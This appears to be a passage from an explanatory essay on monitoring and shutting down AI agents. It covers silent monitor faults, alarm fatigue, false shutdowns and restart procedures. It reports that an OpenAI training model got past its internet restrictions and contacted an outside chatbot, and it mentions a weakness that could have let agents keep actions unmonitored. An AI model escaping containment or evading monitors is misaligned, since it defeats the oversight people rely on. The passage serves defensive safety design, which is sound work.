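The calculation above applies only after an alarm, and a silent fault doesn't raise one. The triggers in the first three rows of the table of responses wait for an alarm or an error, which a dead or disconnected monitor will never send. Only a trigger that reacts to a missing signal can stop the agent in that case. For example, the agent's permission can expire unless the monitor keeps renewing it.

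Which faults the trigger reacts to then depends on what the monitor must do to renew the permission. In the NeMo Guardrails case, the toolkit was running normally and could have kept sending heartbeats indefinitely while its matches blocked nothing. A trigger would have reacted to that fault only if each renewal required the gate to block a test request.

Suppose the test runs every ten minutes and the agent takes 100 steps in that time. If the monitor fails just after a test, the agent can take 100 steps without protection. If 0.1% of steps are violations, the chance of at least one violation in those 100 steps is nearly 10%. The next test should then end the agent's permission, but only if it covers the failed part of the monitor.

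A missing signal gives no information about the agent's behaviour. Every stop it triggers is caused by the monitor, the network or the test itself, and most will happen while the agent is doing nothing wrong. Stopping on a missing signal therefore suits agents that can stop safely. For the agent switching databases, a missing signal should instead start the script that completes or reverses the switch.

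### Operators who switch the monitor off

With the rates above, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would stop about 11 times a day, and ten of those stops would be spurious. An operator who faces this many spurious stops may disable the monitor within a week, and it would then prevent no violations.

Hospitals have long had this problem. People who hear too many alarms tend to stop reacting to them, which is called *alarm fatigue*. A nurse in intensive care deals with 150 to 400 alarms per patient in a shift, and only 5% to 13% of alarms lead to a clinical response, according to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*. The 8.7% in the worked example falls within that range, though an accurate alarm doesn't always require a response.

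Estimates of how many hospital alarms are false vary widely. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a range of 80% to 99% for alarms that are false or clinically insignificant. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study that found only 15.3% of alarms were false and another that found only 16.9% had a proper cause. Part of the difference is probably due to definitions, since some studies count a correct alarm about a change that passes within seconds as false, while others count it as valid.

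Sources agree more about the consequences of false alarms. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites earlier research showing that alarm fatigue increases as the share of false alarms rises from 30% to 70%. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that staff then respond late, set the limits so wide that they endanger patients, or switch the alarms off. It also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which attributed 237 deaths between 2002 and 2004 to neglected alarms.

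*Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* quotes a rule of thumb that people respond to about 90% of alarms from a system they consider 90% reliable, and about 10% from one they consider 10% reliable. If operators of AI agents followed this pattern and had to stop the agent themselves, they would act on 8.7% of the 95 real alarms in the example and stop about eight violations. With the perfect self-check, they would act on 49% and stop about 46, even though the monitor would detect no more violations.

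Even a self-check that discards 10% of the real alarms would help them, because they would then stop about 39. For an automatic trigger guarding "orders", the same self-check did more harm than good. Whether to filter alarms so aggressively therefore depends on who or what acts on them. The rule of thumb is crude, though, because nurses don't pick alarms at random. The same paper notes that they also consider how ill the patient is, how long the alarm lasts and how rarely that device sounds.

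The hospital evidence supports only part of the objection. It mostly concerns people who have to respond to an alarm, whereas an automatic trigger stops the agent whether or not anyone is paying attention. But people can still raise the trigger's threshold or disconnect it, just as hospital staff widen alarm limits. Uber weakened an automatic response with its one-second suppression because it feared false alarms.

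A company should limit false shutdowns as well as missed violations. Engineers in the process industries can set a separate target for each. In one scheme, a false shutdown that costs between €100,000 and €500,000 must have a probability below 1 in 10, and one that costs €20 million to €50 million must have a probability below 1 in a million. Engineers also limit false shutdowns for safety, because starting up and shutting down are the most dangerous phases of running a chemical plant.

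Tuning the controls is better than disconnecting them. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI deliberately made its first controls on an internal model conservative and later adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. A company can also set up the system so that the agent loses its permission to act when the monitor is switched off. An operator annoyed by the stops then gains nothing by disabling the monitor and has a reason to get it repaired.

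None of this justifies ignoring the alarms while the monitor is unreliable. If an agent can do serious harm and its monitor causes ten spurious stops a day, the company may have to accept the stops for now or withdraw the agent's access to anything it could seriously damage.

### A faulty monitor doesn't clear the agent

Suppose the operator investigates an alarm and finds that the monitor has lost its connection to the ticket system. Although the alarm was false, restarting the agent at once would leave it running without a functioning monitor.

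The diagnosis also doesn't show that the agent was behaving well, because an agent can break a rule while its monitor is faulty. If the fault would have caused an alarm whatever the agent did, the alarm is no longer evidence against the agent, and the probability of a violation at that step falls from 8.7% to the usual 0.1%.

The danger lies mainly in the steps that follow. A working monitor would have caught 95% of violations, so each unwatched step adds an expected harm of 0.00095 × *H*. These are the points at which the added harm exceeds the cost of one stop:

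| Harm of a violation, compared with the cost of a stop | Unwatched steps until stopping would have been cheaper |
|---|---|
| 11.5 times | 92 |
| 100 times | 11 |
| 1,000 times | 2 |

This assumes that the repair takes about as long as an ordinary stop. If it takes a week, stopping the agent is more disruptive, but letting it run means a week of unmonitored steps.

The agent's 0.1% violation rate was measured while the monitor worked and may not hold after a fault, so an operator can't assume that a few hours without the monitor don't matter. An attack might have caused the fault, or the agent itself might have. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's internal system had contained a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI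 resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This finding doesn't show that any agent used the weakness, but it's a good reason not to treat a monitor fault as unrelated to the agent until somebody has checked.

The agent doesn't always have to stop completely. If only the adapter for deletions has failed, the agent can keep copying files under the monitors that still work. It can also do whatever a simpler backup check allows. The diagnosis should therefore identify which actions are unmonitored, and the agent should lose permission for those.

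### Restarting the agent

The conditions for restarting an agent depend on why it was stopped. After a violation, something about the agent or its situation has to change, because the same agent with the same instructions may well do the same thing again. After a monitor fault, the agent can stay as it was, but somebody has to repair the monitor and show that it works.

| | After a violation | After a monitor fault |
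|---|---|---|
| Find out | What the agent did and what led to it | What failed and when it last worked |
| Repair | The agent's model, instructions or permissions, and any damage it did | The monitor, its inputs or its connection to the gate |
| Test | Whether the agent still breaks the rule in the same situation | Whether the gate blocks a forbidden test request and allows an approved one |
| Review | Earlier runs of the same agent, for similar violations | Everything the agent did after the monitor last passed a test |
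| Resume | A changed agent, with fewer permissions at first | The same agent, once the monitor has worked steadily for a set time |

The review after a monitor fault can change the diagnosis, because the agent may have committed a violation while the monitor was out of order. If the agent took 1,000 steps in that time, and each step independently had a 0.1% chance of being a violation, the probability of at least one violation is about 63%. If the review finds one, the conditions for a violation apply in addition to those for a monitor fault.

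Old test results may not hold for a repaired monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about one configuration of a system can't be presumed valid after a material change, and a repair can be such a change. The monitor also needs any approvals and withdrawals it missed. Requiring it to work steadily for a period such as ten minutes before the agent resumes keeps the agent from stopping and starting with an unstable connection.

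If nobody can determine the cause, the restart should meet the conditions for both a violation and a monitor fault. This can be slow, which is a drawback of stopping the agent without a diagnosis. The delay is also a reason to keep a better record of the inputs the monitor received, which would shorten later investigations.

Software that restarts agents automatically has to distinguish between kinds of stops. When OpenAI's misalignment monitoring blocks a request, it returns a distinct error code. An application can then refer the case to a person instead of retrying as it would after a brief outage.

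A restart can also be gradual. Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the crash in Tempe and resumed them nine months later, after an internal and an external review. It started with a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour, two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking on. These precautions reduced the harm a remaining fault could do, whether in the driving system or in the safeguards.

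### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model in training got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

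In this case the alarm was real and detection took at most 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about 150. A perfect diagnosis wouldn't have helped, because the fault lay between the alarm and the stop. A shutdown trigger therefore needs confirmation that the run has ended, and a second way to end it if no confirmation arrives. Both are needed even if a person has acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said that work would resume after it had validated its fixes and completed further adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The model that had broken out of its limits, however, would not resume training. TechSpot reports that OpenAI planned a new run instead, with additional changes to the model's alignment.

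Training resumed on October 1, with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had first improved its monitoring and shutdown systems and used teams of AI agents to search for ways out of the restricted environments. The agents found weaknesses, which OpenAI says it repaired. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

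An earlier pause had also ended in stages. In August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its latest models intended for release, during which it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale, where a remaining fault would presumably do less damage.

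In both pauses, OpenAI itself decided whether it had met the conditions for a restart. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations published their findings on October 22, three weeks after training had resumed, and said they hadn't verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.
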